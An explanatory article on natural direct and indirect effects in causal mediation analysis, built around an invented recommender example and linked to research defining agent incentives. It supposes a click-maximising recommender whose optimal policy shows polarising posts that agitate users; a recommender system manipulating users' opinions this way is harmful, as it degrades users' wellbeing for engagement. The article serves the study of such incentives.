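# Natural indirect effects and their use in defining agent incentives

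## Causal models of a decision

A natural indirect effect is the part of a cause's effect on an outcome that passes through a chosen intermediate variable. Judea Pearl defined it in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), with medicine, discrimination law and business policy in mind. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses it to define when an artificial agent has an incentive to control part of its environment.

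Both uses depend on whether an agent's choice achieved its goal through a change that people care about, or merely caused that change. A lorry driver who takes the short road through a village at night wakes the villagers, but waking them does not get the driver home sooner. A driver who sounds the horn to clear the road does get home sooner, because people heard it. The noise may be equally bad in both cases. Distinguishing them requires a model of what causes what, because a list of choices and outcomes does not show how each choice achieved its goal.

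Take a recommender system that picks one post to show to a user. Everitt and colleagues discuss such a system, whose designers want clicks but do not want polarising content to manipulate users into clicking more predictably. In a stripped-down version, the post is either neutral (D = 0) or polarising (D = 1), the user's opinion then becomes calm (M = 0) or agitated (M = 1), and the user clicks once or not at all. Clicks are the utility U. The chance of agitation is 0.2 after a neutral post and 0.7 after a polarising one, and the expected clicks depend on both the post and the opinion:

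| | Calm (M = 0) | Agitated (M = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral post (D = 0) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Polarising post (D = 1) | 0.20 | 0.60 |

All of these numbers are inventions for the sake of illustration.

### Equations and background terms

A structural causal model is a set of equations that fixes each variable from its direct causes and a random background term. Beyond the choice of post, the recommender needs one equation for the opinion and one for the clicks:

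M = f_M(D, E_M)

U = f_U(D, M, E_U)

The post (D) directly affects the opinion (M), and both directly affect the clicks (U). Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives a graph with D → M, D → U and M → U. The arrows cannot form a loop. M is a mediator because it lies on a path from the decision to the outcome.

The background terms E_M and E_U stand for whatever about the user the model leaves out. In the first equation, E_M could be a whole number from 1 to 100, with each equally likely. The user then becomes agitated after a neutral post if E_M is at most 20, and after a polarising post if it is at most 70. E_U can be a second number of the same kind, and the user clicks if it is at most 30, 40, 20 or 60, depending on the cell of the table. The functions themselves are deterministic, so somebody who knew both numbers would know exactly how this user responds to either post.

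This way of describing a person comes from decision theory, where an act and the state of the world together determine the consequence. Heckerman and Shachter base their account of causation on that idea in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995). In their example, a smoker can continue or quit, and can get cancer or not, which makes four possible states of the world: cancer either way, cancer in neither case, cancer only after continuing, and cancer only after quitting. Nobody can observe which state is actual, since nobody can both continue and quit. A background term labels such a state. A user with E_M = 15 becomes agitated after either post, a user with E_M = 50 only after the polarising post, and a user with E_M = 90 after neither.

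Everitt and colleagues also require the background terms to be independent of one another. For the recommender, this means that E_M carries no information about E_U. This assumption would fail if some users slept badly and bad sleep made them both easier to agitate and quicker to tap on anything. Agitated users would then click more partly because they slept badly, and a modeller who left sleep out would overestimate the effect of opinion on clicks. The remedy is to add sleep to the model as a variable, if one can measure it.

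The independence of background terms is a convention of this framework, not of causal models in general. Correa, Lee and Bareinboim (2021), in *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments*, allow two variables to share a background term, which they mark with a two-headed arrow. *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* uses the usual names, Markovian for models with independent terms and semi-Markovian for models that permit correlated ones. Independence holds by construction in the invented example, but it is a strong assumption for real users, because the traits that make people excitable plausibly also affect their clicking.

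### Interventions and counterfactuals

Suppose the recommender shows each post to half of its users. Among the agitated users, 0.7 / (0.2 + 0.7), or about 78%, saw the polarising post. If somebody instead makes every user agitated by other means, agitation no longer carries information about which post a user saw, and only 50% of the agitated users saw the polarising one.

The second case is an intervention, written do(M = 1), which replaces the equation for M with the constant M = 1 and leaves every other equation and the distribution of the background terms unchanged. The resulting model is called a submodel. This definition has long been stable, and *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (2026) still uses it.

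The surgery is trivial to perform on a model, but it can be hard to say which real actions count as instances of it. Heckerman and Shachter consider giving someone a large sum of stolen money, along with the knowledge that it is stolen, as an intervention on how wealthy he considers himself. It qualifies if he does not care where money comes from, but not for a more typical person, whose happiness it would affect directly as well as through wealth. Recognising a clean intervention therefore requires a fair amount of causal knowledge. The same is true of do(M = 1), because an insult that agitates the user may also drive him off the site.

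A potential response is the value a variable would take under an intervention. M_1 is the user's opinion had the post been polarising, and U_0 is the number of clicks had the post been neutral. In *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), Tian and Pearl explain how to compute a potential response by replacing the intervened variable's equation with a constant and solving for the variable of interest. They also state a consistency condition, which here means that U_1 equals U if the post was in fact polarising. The model defines both M_0 and M_1 for every user, because both are computed from the same background number, although only one of them occurs.

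That last feature gives the model its power, and it is also the feature most open to objection. The equation for the opinion used a single number from 1 to 100. A different modeller might give each user two independent numbers, one that matters after a neutral post and one that matters after a polarising post, with the same cut-offs of 20 and 70. The two versions divide the users up differently:

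| Kind of user | One number | Two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Either post agitates them | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Only the polarising post does | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Only the neutral post does | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Neither post does | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Both columns yield the correct agitation rates, 0.2 for the neutral post and 0.7 for the polarising post. In the first version, the polarising post would also have agitated every user whom the neutral post agitates. In the second, it would have agitated only 0.14 / 0.20, or 70%, of them. No experiment that shows each user one post could settle which version is right. More generally, structural models can give the same results for every intervention and still give different counterfactuals, as Carey (2024) points out in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, an Oxford doctoral thesis.

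Some statisticians prefer to avoid this extra structure. Dawid (2014) defends a decision-theoretic treatment of causality that needs only a small extension of ordinary statistics, and considers it "more straightforward philosophically" than approaches that use potential responses or deterministic functions. The objection has force because, as the table above shows, structural models can contain distinctions that the evidence may never support. But some questions need the structure. Carey sorts causal queries into three levels (association, intervention and counterfactual) and notes that a causal Bayesian network, which has interventions but no structural functions, can address only the first two. It therefore can't address whether a choice had its effect through a change, which is a counterfactual question.

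Defining a natural indirect effect requires a nested counterfactual, a potential response in which one variable takes the value it would have had under a different intervention. For the recommender, an example is the clicks the neutral post would get if the opinion were what the polarising post would have made it, written U_{0,M_1}. Pearl gives a medical example in which a drug causes headaches, patients with headaches take aspirin, and aspirin has its own effect on the disease. One can ask whether a patient denied the drug would recover if given as much aspirin as he would have taken on the drug.

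The calculation for a single user has two steps. First solve the model under do(D = 1) and note the resulting opinion, M_1. Then solve it again with D = 0 and the opinion held at that value, keeping the same background numbers. Take a user with E_M = 50 and E_U = 35:

- After the neutral post he stays calm. The cut-off for a click is 30, so he does not click.
- After the polarising post he becomes agitated. The cut-off is 60, and he clicks.
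- With the neutral post and the opinion that the polarising post would have produced, he is agitated and the cut-off is 40. He clicks.
- With the polarising post and the opinion that the neutral post would have produced, he is calm and the cut-off is 20. He does not click.

Whether this user clicks depends only on their opinion, not on which post is shown. Other users respond differently, so an assessment of the recommender has to average over users.

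Correa and colleagues make the construction precise by widening the notion of an intervention. Instead of replacing the equation for M with a constant, they allow a function of the background terms to replace it, and M_1 is such a function. They then prove that any nested counterfactual unfolds into ordinary ones. Writing U_{d,m} for the clicks under do(D = d, M = m), the theorem gives:

P(U_{0,M_1} = 1) = P(U_{0,0} = 1, M_1 = 0) + P(U_{0,1} = 1, M_1 = 1)

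The right-hand side groups users by the opinion that the polarising post would give them, and counts how many in each group would click on the neutral post while holding that opinion. The counterfactuals are no longer nested, but each term still combines a response under D = 0 with a response under D = 1, and no user experiences both conditions. When the two posts are the same, there is nothing to combine, and U_{0,M_0} is just U_0.

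### From a causal model to a decision model

So far D has been a variable like any other, with no agent choosing its value and no goal. Decision analysts add both with an influence diagram, a tool that dates from the mid-1970s. Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, in *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*, describe it as a de facto standard for Bayesian decision problems. The diagram is a graph with three kinds of node: decisions, which the agent sets; utilities, which the agent aims to maximize; and ordinary variables. In the recommender example, D is the decision, U the utility and M an ordinary variable. By convention, no arrow leaves a utility node. An arrow into a decision means that the agent observes the variable at the arrow's tail before choosing.

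An ordinary influence diagram is only partly causal. Carey explains that it specifies the causal relation between a decision and the variables downstream of it, but not the causal relations among those downstream variables. With suitable probabilities, a model in which clicks influence opinions can predict which post earns more clicks just as well as one in which opinions influence clicks, but it can't be used to determine whether the clicks came about through the opinions. Heckerman and Shachter's *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (1994) introduced the term "causal influence diagram" for a special class of diagrams meant to fix this kind of defect. Everitt and colleagues use the term for any influence diagram whose arrows reflect the causal structure of the environment.

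The diagram only shows which variables depend on which. Adding the functions and the background terms gives a structural causal influence model, which has an equation for every variable except the decision. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to a 2002 paper by Dawid. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) shows how little this differs from an ordinary causal model. It first models a lecture with three ordinary variables: whether it is online, how many students attend, and how well the students do in the test. It then lets a lecturer who cares about the test results choose whether the lecture is online. That variable no longer has an equation, the test results become the utility, and the rest of the model stays the same.

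A policy, which is a rule from observations to decisions, fills the gap. The rule can also use its own background term, E_D, so that the agent can randomise. The recommender in the example observes nothing, so its policy is either to show a fixed post or to choose randomly between the two posts. If it could observe whether each user was calm or agitated on arrival, a policy would have to specify a post for each case, and there would be four deterministic policies.

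A policy has the same form as the missing equation for D, so inserting it gives an ordinary structural causal model with one equation per variable. Interventions, potential responses and nested counterfactuals then apply without new definitions. The intervention do(D = 0) overrides the policy just as do(M = 1) overrides the equation for the opinion. U without a subscript denotes the actual clicks, meaning those that occur when the agent follows the policy.

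An optimal policy maximises expected utility in the model. Everitt and colleagues use optimal policies to understand and predict the behaviour of machine learning systems trained on an objective. The accuracy of these predictions depends on the quality of the model and the training. They consider only models with a single decision, which cover supervised learning, contextual bandits (systems that repeatedly pick one option and see its reward) and, if one treats the choice of a whole policy as the decision, longer sequential tasks.

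Finding the optimal policy for the recommender takes two sums. For each post, weight the expected clicks in each state of opinion by the chance of that state:

- Neutral post: 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.32
- Polarising post: 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.06 + 0.42 = 0.48

A policy that shows the polarising post with probability p averages 0.32 + 0.16p clicks per user, which is largest at p = 1. The only optimal policy is therefore to always show the polarising post, even though calm users click on it less often than on the neutral post.

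## Defining and computing natural direct and indirect effects

The polarising post earns 0.16 more clicks per user than the neutral one. Part of that difference may come directly from the post, which could be more or less clickable whatever the user's mood, and part from the agitation it causes. The direct part is easier to isolate because, if we change the post while holding the user's opinion fixed, any change in clicks must come along the arrow D → U.

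The indirect effect cannot be isolated in the same way. Fixing M blocks the path through M, but the direct path D → U has no intermediate variable to fix. Fixing D doesn't help either, because then nothing changes M. In linear models, researchers could subtract the direct effect from the total effect and call the remainder indirect. In a nonlinear model, the size of the direct effect can depend on the value at which M is fixed, so the remainder has no single value. Pearl concluded in a 2000 book that the concept of an indirect effect had no operational meaning, but in 2001 he published a definition that gave it one.

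Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, had already considered how to separate the direct effect of an exposure from effects relayed through an intermediate variable. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, explain the idea with an imaginary trial of a programme that gets smokers to quit. Quitting reduces both hypertension and heart attacks, and the investigators want to know how much of the reduction in heart attacks does not come from the reduction in hypertension. Robins and Greenland's method compares each person's outcome if he kept smoking with his outcome if he quit but had the blood pressure he would have had if he had kept smoking. Pearl adopted this definition, renamed it and tied it to causal graphs, which allowed him to extend it to any chosen set of paths.

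### Holding the mediator still

A direct effect is the effect of the decision when the mediator stays the same. As Richardson and Rotnitzky point out, the competing definitions differ over what "stays the same" means.

The controlled direct effect fixes the mediator at one value m for everybody:

CDE(m) = E[U_{1,m}] − E[U_{0,m}]

The controlled direct effect is the change in expected clicks when the post changes from neutral to polarising while every user's opinion is held at m. If every user is calm, the polarising post changes expected clicks by 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10. If every user is agitated, it changes them by 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. Each value of the mediator has its own controlled direct effect, and in this example the two effects have opposite signs.

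The natural direct effect lets each user keep the opinion he would have had under the reference value, which is the decision from which one measures the change. With the neutral post as the reference value:

NDE = E[U_{1,M_0}] − E[U_{0,M_0}]

Each user keeps the mood they would have had after seeing the neutral post, whether calm or agitated, and only the post changes. The result is a single number for the whole population.

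Pearl illustrates how controlled and natural direct effects can differ with a patient who takes aspirin if and only if he receives a drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. If his aspirin is fixed at some positive dose, he recovers only if he receives the drug, so the controlled direct effect at that dose is not zero. The natural direct effect is computed with aspirin held at the amount he takes without the drug, which is none, so the drug does nothing and the effect is zero.

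Both answers are correct, and they suit different decisions. A doctor deciding whether to encourage aspirin during the treatment needs the controlled effects with and without aspirin. The manufacturer may instead want to reformulate the drug so that it no longer causes headaches, which are the reason patients on it take aspirin. That decision requires the natural direct effect, which shows that the reformulated drug would not work for this patient. The reformulation would remove only the drug's influence on headaches. This differs from an intervention that sets headaches to zero, because people would still get headaches for other reasons and take aspirin for them. Pearl's definition describes the removal of the drug's influence without adding a variable for it.

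Richardson and Rotnitzky describe another option, the principal stratum direct effect, which restricts attention to people whose mediator would take the same value under either decision. Its advantage is that it doesn't require imagining an intervention on the mediator. In the one-number version of the recommender, 20% of users are agitated after either post and 30% are calm after either post, and the effects of the polarising post in these two groups are 0.20 and −0.10. The calculation excludes the remaining half of users, whom only the polarising post agitates. This definition is therefore of little help to the designers, who are worried about those users.

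### Moving only the mediator

The natural indirect effect reverses the roles. The decision stays at its reference value, and the mediator takes the value it would have had under the other decision:

NIE = E[U_{0,M_1}] − E[U_{0,M_0}]

For the recommender, the natural indirect effect is the change in expected clicks if every user still saw the neutral post but held the opinion that the polarising post would have given them. The definition does not need a variable on the direct path, because the post in the equation for clicks stays neutral and so the direct path D → U contributes nothing to the effect.

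Pearl's hiring example shows what the two natural effects measure. Let D be an applicant's sex, M the applicant's qualifications and U the hiring decision, with men as the reference group. The natural direct effect is the expected change in the hiring of men if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women. The natural indirect effect is the expected change in the hiring of men if men trained until their qualifications had the same distribution as women's.

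A court in a discrimination case is interested in the direct effect. Pearl quotes a 1996 appeals court ruling in which the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race, age or sex "and everything else had been the same". A legislator may be interested in the indirect effect, which could be used to predict how much hiring would still differ by sex after a law forbids employers to ask about it. If employers have no other way of finding out, any remaining difference must come from qualifications.

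Pearl also gives two examples from business. A firm considering hiding a decision from a competitor needs to know the decision's effect without the competitor's reaction, which is a direct effect. If the firm is instead considering bluffing the competitor into believing it has made the decision, it needs to know the effect of the reaction alone, which is an indirect effect. In each of these cases, someone disables one influence and leaves the others active, which is different from fixing a variable at a constant.

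### Calculating the effects for the recommender

Let v(d, d') be the expected utility when the decision is d but the mediator takes the value it would have had under d'. In symbols, v(d, d') = E[U_{d,M_{d'}}]. For the recommender, v(0,0) = 0.32 and v(1,1) = 0.48 are just the ordinary expected clicks for each post. The other two values are averages of nested counterfactuals. To get them, take the expected clicks from the row for post d and weight them by the chances of calm and agitation after post d':

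- v(1,0) = 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.28
- v(0,1) = 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.37

The weighting relies on the independence of the background terms E_M and E_U. With independent terms, the one-number and two-number versions of the opinion equation give the same four values, because each v combines the clicks with the opinion under only one post. (Without independence the weighting can go wrong, which is a large part of the difficulty in estimating these effects from data.)

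For a change from a reference value r to another decision d, the effects are differences between these numbers:

- Total effect: v(d, d) − v(r, r)
- Natural direct effect: v(d, r) − v(r, r)
- Natural indirect effect: v(r, d) − v(r, r)

For the change from neutral to polarising, the total effect is 0.48 − 0.32 = 0.16. The natural direct effect is 0.28 − 0.32 = −0.04. The natural indirect effect is 0.37 − 0.32 = 0.05.

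The natural direct effect is the average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by how common each opinion is after the neutral post: 0.8 × (−0.10) + 0.2 × 0.20 = −0.04. The natural indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, because the polarising post raises the chance of agitation by 0.5 and agitation adds 0.10 clicks to a neutral post.

The polarising post would do slightly worse than the neutral one if it left opinions as the neutral post does, and the neutral post would do slightly better if it caused the same agitation as the polarising one. These two effects sum to 0.01, while the total effect is 0.16.

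### Why the parts do not add up

The missing 0.15 comes from an interaction between the post and the opinion. Agitation adds 0.10 clicks to a neutral post but 0.40 to a polarising one, a difference of 0.30. The indirect effect leaves out this extra 0.30 because it keeps the post neutral. The direct effect leaves it out for newly agitated users because it keeps everybody's opinion as it would be under the neutral post. The polarising post newly agitates half of the users, so the missing amount is half of 0.30, or 0.15.

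For example, a user with E_M = 50 and E_U = 50 becomes agitated only after the polarising post. He clicks only if he sees that post while agitated, because the cut-off is 60 in that condition and 20, 30 and 40 in the others. Changing only the post or only his opinion does not make him click, so both natural effects are zero for him, even though replacing the neutral post with the polarising one does make him click.

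Users of this kind, with E_M from 21 to 70 and E_U from 41 to 60, make up 10% of the population and account for 0.10 of the gap. The other 0.05 comes from users with the same range of E_M but with E_U from 21 to 30. They click unless they see the polarising post while calm. Their direct effect is −1 and their indirect effect is 0, but their total effect is also 0 because the polarising post would not leave them calm.

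An interaction can account for an entire effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* recounts an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates certain proteins and then attacks the disease jointly with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so starting from no treatment, the natural direct and indirect effects are both zero, even though the drug works. The two natural effects therefore need not add up to the total effect.

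Pearl proves an identity that does hold in general:

total effect (0 → 1) = indirect effect (0 → 1) − direct effect (1 → 0)

The last term is the direct effect of switching from the polarising post back to the neutral one while opinions stay as the polarising post made them. It equals v(0,1) − v(1,1) = 0.37 − 0.48 = −0.11. The identity then gives 0.05 − (−0.11) = 0.16, as it should.

Such relationships, which Pearl calls strange, just describe how to get from v(0,0) to v(1,1) in two steps. Changing the opinions first and the post second takes expected clicks from 0.32 to 0.37 and then to 0.48. Changing the post first takes them from 0.32 to 0.28 and then to 0.48. Both orders give a total increase of 0.16. The natural direct and indirect effects measured from the neutral post are the first steps of the two different orders, so they need not add up to the total increase.

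In a linear model they do add up. Suppose that

M = aD + E_M

U = bM + cD + E_U

Substituting the first equation into the second gives v(d, d') = cd + abd' plus a constant. For the change from 0 to 1, the direct effect is c, the indirect effect is ab, and the total effect is c + ab. The reverse direct effect is −c, so Pearl's identity reduces to the sum of the direct and indirect effects. The controlled direct effect is also c at every value of M. Richardson and Rotnitzky say this is why the older literature on linear structural equations never distinguished controlled from natural direct effects.

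One can write the recommender in a similar form:

v(d, d') = 0.32 − 0.04d + 0.05d' + 0.15dd'

It differs from the linear case only in the product term at the end. The definitions differ only in where they count that 0.15.

### The choice of reference value

An analyst could also take the polarising post as the reference, instead of the neutral post used so far, and work out how many clicks would be lost if the post stayed polarising but opinions went back to what the neutral post would have made them. This loss is v(1,1) − v(1,0) = 0.48 − 0.28 = 0.20. (Pearl's formula for the change from polarising to neutral gives −0.20, because it counts a loss as a negative change.) The mediator's contribution is 0.05 measured from the neutral post and 0.20 measured from the polarising post. Both figures are correct, and they differ because agitation adds more clicks when the post is polarising.

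Robins and Greenland had names for these alternatives. As *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) explains them, a "pure" effect picks up none of the interaction and a "total" effect includes it. For the recommender:

| | Pure | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | v(1,0) − v(0,0) = −0.04 | v(1,1) − v(0,1) = 0.11 |
| Indirect effect | v(0,1) − v(0,0) = 0.05 | v(1,1) − v(1,0) = 0.20 |

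Adding the pure effect of one kind (direct or indirect) to the total effect of the other always gives the total effect of the decision. Here, −0.04 + 0.20 and 0.11 + 0.05 both equal 0.16. Adding the two pure effects leaves out the interaction, while adding the two total effects counts it twice.

Pearl uses "natural indirect effect" for the pure indirect effect, which is 0.05 in the recommender. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) and *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) use it for the total indirect effect, which would be 0.20. Under their convention, the direct and indirect effects conveniently sum to the total effect. But two analysts could report figures that differ by a factor of four under the same name, so comparing results requires checking which formula each one used. Here the term always has Pearl's meaning, and the reference value is stated where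 it matters.

A third option is to report the interaction separately. *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect* (VanderWeele, 2013) divides the total effect into a direct effect, a pure indirect effect and a "mediated interactive effect". For the recommender, these are −0.04, 0.05 and 0.15. The mediated interactive effect is v(1,1) − v(0,1) − v(1,0) + v(0,0).

As *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes, VanderWeele later split the direct effect as well, into a controlled direct effect at some fixed value of the mediator and an interaction relative to that value. The recommender's direct effect of −0.04 becomes −0.10 + 0.06 if the fixed value is calm, and 0.20 − 0.24 if it is agitated. Because the fixed value is arbitrary, these two pieces are less informative about the recommender than the three-way division is. The four-part version is still used, for example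 in the overview *Causal mediation analysis*.

Percentages require the same caution. Richardson and Rotnitzky describe the ratio of the pure direct effect to the total effect as the fraction of the effect that bypasses the mediator. For the recommender, that fraction is −25%, which leaves 125% for the path through opinion. These percentages are arithmetically correct, but they should not be read as shares of a whole, because the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs and the interaction is counted entirely in the indirect effect.

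How much the reference matters depends on the strength of the interaction. In the drug and protein example, the indirect effect is zero when the reference is no treatment. If the reference is treatment instead, deactivating the proteins while continuing the drug removes the whole benefit, so the path through the proteins accounts for all of it. Defining an agent's incentives also requires choosing a reference value, and Everitt and colleagues use the optimal decision.

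### Effects along chosen paths

With one mediator, there are only two paths from the decision to the outcome, but adding mediators creates more paths, which begin to share variables. A path-specific effect is the effect carried by a chosen set of causal paths, with the other paths held at their reference state.

Pearl demonstrates the construction on a model with three equations. In the recommender's terms, suppose that a post D affects the user's agitation M, that the post and the agitation both affect how many comments W the user writes, and that agitation and comments both affect the clicks U:

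M = f_M(D, E_M)

W = f_W(M, D, E_W)

U = f_U(M, W, E_U)

Three paths now lead from the post to the clicks: D → M → U, D → W → U, and D → M → W → U. Suppose we want to isolate the effect along the longest path, where the post agitates the user, the agitation makes him comment, and the commenting leads to clicks. We can't hold M or W fixed, because both have to change for the post to affect clicks along that path.

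Pearl's solution is to change the inputs of the equations and leave the variables free. For every arrow that is not on the chosen path, replace the input with the value it would have had under the reference decision r. Two arrows on the unwanted paths need this treatment, D → W and M → U:

M = f_M(D, E_M)

W = f_W(M, r, E_W)

U = f_U(M_r, W, E_U)

The path-specific effect is the total effect of D on U in this modified model. The post still changes the agitation, which still changes the comments. But the equation for comments uses the reference post, and the equation for clicks uses the agitation that the reference post would have caused.

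As a numerical example, suppose there are no background terms and M = D, W = M + D and U = 3M + 2W. All three variables are zero when D = 0, while D = 1 gives an agitation of 1, comments of 2 and clicks of 7. In the modified model with r = 0, setting D = 1 gives an agitation of 1, comments of 1 + 0 = 1 and clicks of 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2. The effect along the long path, D → M → W → U, is therefore 2 clicks. The same procedure gives 3 for D → M → U and 2 for D → W → U. Because the model is linear, the three effects add up to the total effect of 7.

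The natural effects in the simpler model are special cases. In that model, only the equation for clicks has two causes, the post and the opinion. Replacing the post in that equation with the reference post leaves only the path through opinion active and gives the natural indirect effect. Replacing the opinion with M_r leaves only the direct arrow active and gives the natural direct effect.

Path-specific effects also clarify what an indirect effect "through" one of several mediators includes. If the post stays at 0, the agitation takes the value it would have had under D = 1, and the comments respond to it, the clicks rise by 3 + 2 = 5. If the post and the agitation both stay at 0 and the comments take the value they would have had under D = 1, which is 2, the clicks rise by 4. These effects add up to 9, more than the total effect of 7, because both include the long path, which runs through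 the agitation and the comments. So even in a linear model, one cannot add up indirect effects through different variables if one of those variables influences another.

The modified model for the long path also uses two values of the same user's agitation at once, M_1 in the equation for comments and M_0 in the equation for clicks. The effect can therefore depend on how the two values are related within a single person, and the one-number and two-number versions of the opinion equation differ in exactly this respect. Independent background terms no longer help. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, describe the same obstacle in a related graph, where the formula contains both potential values of one variable and there is no way to eliminate either. Pearl noted that the data do not determine the effect along the long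 path even in a Markovian model, and left readers to work out which sets of paths avoid the problem.

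## Estimating an indirect effect from experiments, data or a simulator

The calculations so far started from known equations. An analyst studying a real recommender instead has records of posts, opinions and clicks, and perhaps permission to run experiments. If experiments are allowed, two of the four expected utilities are easy to estimate. The analyst can show the neutral post to one random group of users to estimate v(0,0) = 0.32, and the polarising post to another to estimate v(1,1) = 0.48.

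The indirect effect also requires v(0,1), the clicks on a neutral post from users who hold the opinion that the polarising post would have given them. The analyst can learn that opinion for a particular user only by showing him the polarising post, and then it is too late to see how he would have responded to the neutral one. Pearl, crediting Robins and Greenland, notes that measuring this requires testing the same people twice, and that two separate groups are no substitute, however well randomised. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, allow an exception for cross-over trials, in which each participant receives both treatments in turn. Valid cross-over trials are rare, and one would be difficult here because a user cannot unread a post in the way that a drug can leave the body between the two periods.

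A few study designs avoid the problem by disabling one of the two influences. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti, 2006) describes a study in which managers judge the CVs of men and women after the researchers have changed every applicant's stated sex to male. The women's CVs still reflect their own qualifications, so any remaining difference in promotions is an indirect effect through qualifications. Placebo trials isolate the direct effect instead. Both groups take a tablet, so they are equally likely to believe they are being treated, unless the active ingredient has a side effect that patients notice. The recommender has no equivalent design, because the same words agitate the user and attract the click.

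### Pearl's condition and formula

Pearl's solution is to combine two experiments. One sets both the post and the opinion at random, which gives the expected clicks E[U_{0,m}] on a neutral post for each opinion m. The other randomises only the post and records how often each opinion follows. Neither experiment shows v(0,1), but one can again group users by the opinion that the polarising post would give them:

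v(0,1) = Σ_m E[U_{0,m} | M_1 = m] × P(M_1 = m)

The second factor comes from the experiment on posts. The first is the expected clicks on a neutral post at opinion m within one of these groups, and nobody can pick out the users who belong to it. Pearl therefore assumes that they are no different from other users in this respect:

U_{0,m} ⊥ M_1 | W for every m

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and W is a set of measured characteristics, such as age, that neither the post nor the opinion affects. Among users with the same W, the opinion that the polarising post would produce then carries no information about how they would respond to a neutral post. The condition gives:

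NIE = Σ_{w,m} E[U_{0,m} | w] × [P(M_1 = m | w) − P(M_0 = m | w)] × P(w)

If no two of the variables D, M and U have an unmeasured common cause, ordinary records can replace both experiments, and the formula becomes:

NIE = Σ_m E[U | D = 0, M = m] × [P(M = m | D = 1) − P(M = m | D = 0)]

Suppose the records cover 2,000 users of the recommender:

| Post | Opinion | Users | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
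| Neutral | Calm | 800 | 240 |
| Neutral | Agitated | 200 | 80 |
| Polarising | Calm | 300 | 60 |
| Polarising | Agitated | 700 | 420 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the click rate on the neutral post for each opinion: 240/800 = 0.30 for calm users and 80/200 = 0.40 for agitated ones.
2. Find how the share of each opinion changes from the neutral post to the polarising one. Calm falls from 0.8 to 0.3 and agitated rises from 0.2 to 0.7.
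3. Multiply each click rate by the change in share and add the results: 0.30 × (−0.5) + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.05.

This matches the value computed from the equations. The calculation doesn't use clicks on the polarising post. The neutral post must leave some users calm and others agitated, because otherwise one of the click rates in the first step would be missing.

The same records can mislead if an unmeasured trait affects both opinions and clicks. Suppose that half of the users had slept badly, and that the two halves differ as follows:

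| | Slept well | Slept badly |
|---|---|---|
| Agitated after the neutral post | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Agitated after the polarising post | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Clicks on the neutral post when calm | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Clicks on the neutral post when agitated | 0.28 | 0.44 |

Pooling the halves reproduces the click rates of 0.30 and 0.40 and the same shares of calm and agitated users. But within each half, agitation raises the click rate on a neutral post by only 0.05, and the polarising post raises the chance of agitation by 0.5. The indirect effect is therefore 0.025, half the estimate from the pooled records. An analyst who has measured sleep can get the correct value by following the three steps in each half and averaging the results.

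Pearl chooses W by drawing the causal graph, deleting every arrow that leaves D or M, and checking that W blocks all remaining connections between M and U. No W is needed if the model's background terms are independent and the graph includes every common cause.

### Two models that no experiment can separate

An experiment that set opinions at random would reveal the problem with sleep, because the click rates would be 0.31 and 0.36 instead of 0.30 and 0.40. Pearl's condition can also fail in a way that no experiment would detect.

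Let M_0 and M_1 be independent fair coins, each showing 0 or 1. When D = 1, the outcome is a separate fair coin. When D = 0 and M is set to m, two models give different rules:

- **Model A:** the outcome is 1 exactly when m equals M_1.
- **Model B:** the outcome is 1 exactly when m equals a fresh coin.

In both models, the mediator M and the outcome each equal 1 with probability 1/2 and are independent of each other when an experimenter sets only D, and the outcome still equals 1 with probability 1/2 when the experimenter sets both D and M, whatever the chosen values.

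The indirect effect from 0 to 1 nevertheless differs between the two models. In both, the outcome is 1 with probability 0.5 when D = 0 and M is left alone, so v(0,0) = 0.5. The value v(0,1) is the expected outcome when D = 0 and M is set to M_1. In model A the mediator then always matches M_1, so v(0,1) = 1 and the indirect effect is 0.5. In model B the mediator matches the fresh coin only half the time, so v(0,1) = 0.5 and the indirect effect is 0. Pearl's formula gives 0 for both models because the decision doesn't change how often the mediator is 1. That is wrong for model A, where M_1 completely determines the response to each setting of the mediator.

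Robins and colleagues give a less contrived example than the coins. Ivermectin, a drug for river blindness, harms the sight of some patients because the larvae it kills provoke an immune reaction. In their hypothetical study, one group joins a trial that assigns the drug at random and provides a clinic offering immune suppressants. A comparison group has no clinic, and its members decide for themselves whether to buy the drug from local shops. A fire has destroyed the records of who took the suppressants. D is whether a person is in the trial, M is whether they take the drug, and U is their eyesight.

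Some people are more inclined than others to accept medical care. In the comparison group, this inclination affects who takes the drug, but it has no other effect on eyesight because there are no suppressants to accept. In the trial, it affects eyesight through the suppressants, but random assignment determines who takes the drug. The inclination is therefore not a common cause of M and U in either group, but it connects the choice a person would make outside the trial, M_0, with the eyesight they would have inside it, U_{1,m}. The natural direct effect combines those two quantities, so Pearl's formula can give the wrong value for it. Even a trial that randomised both the clinic and the drug would not reveal the error.

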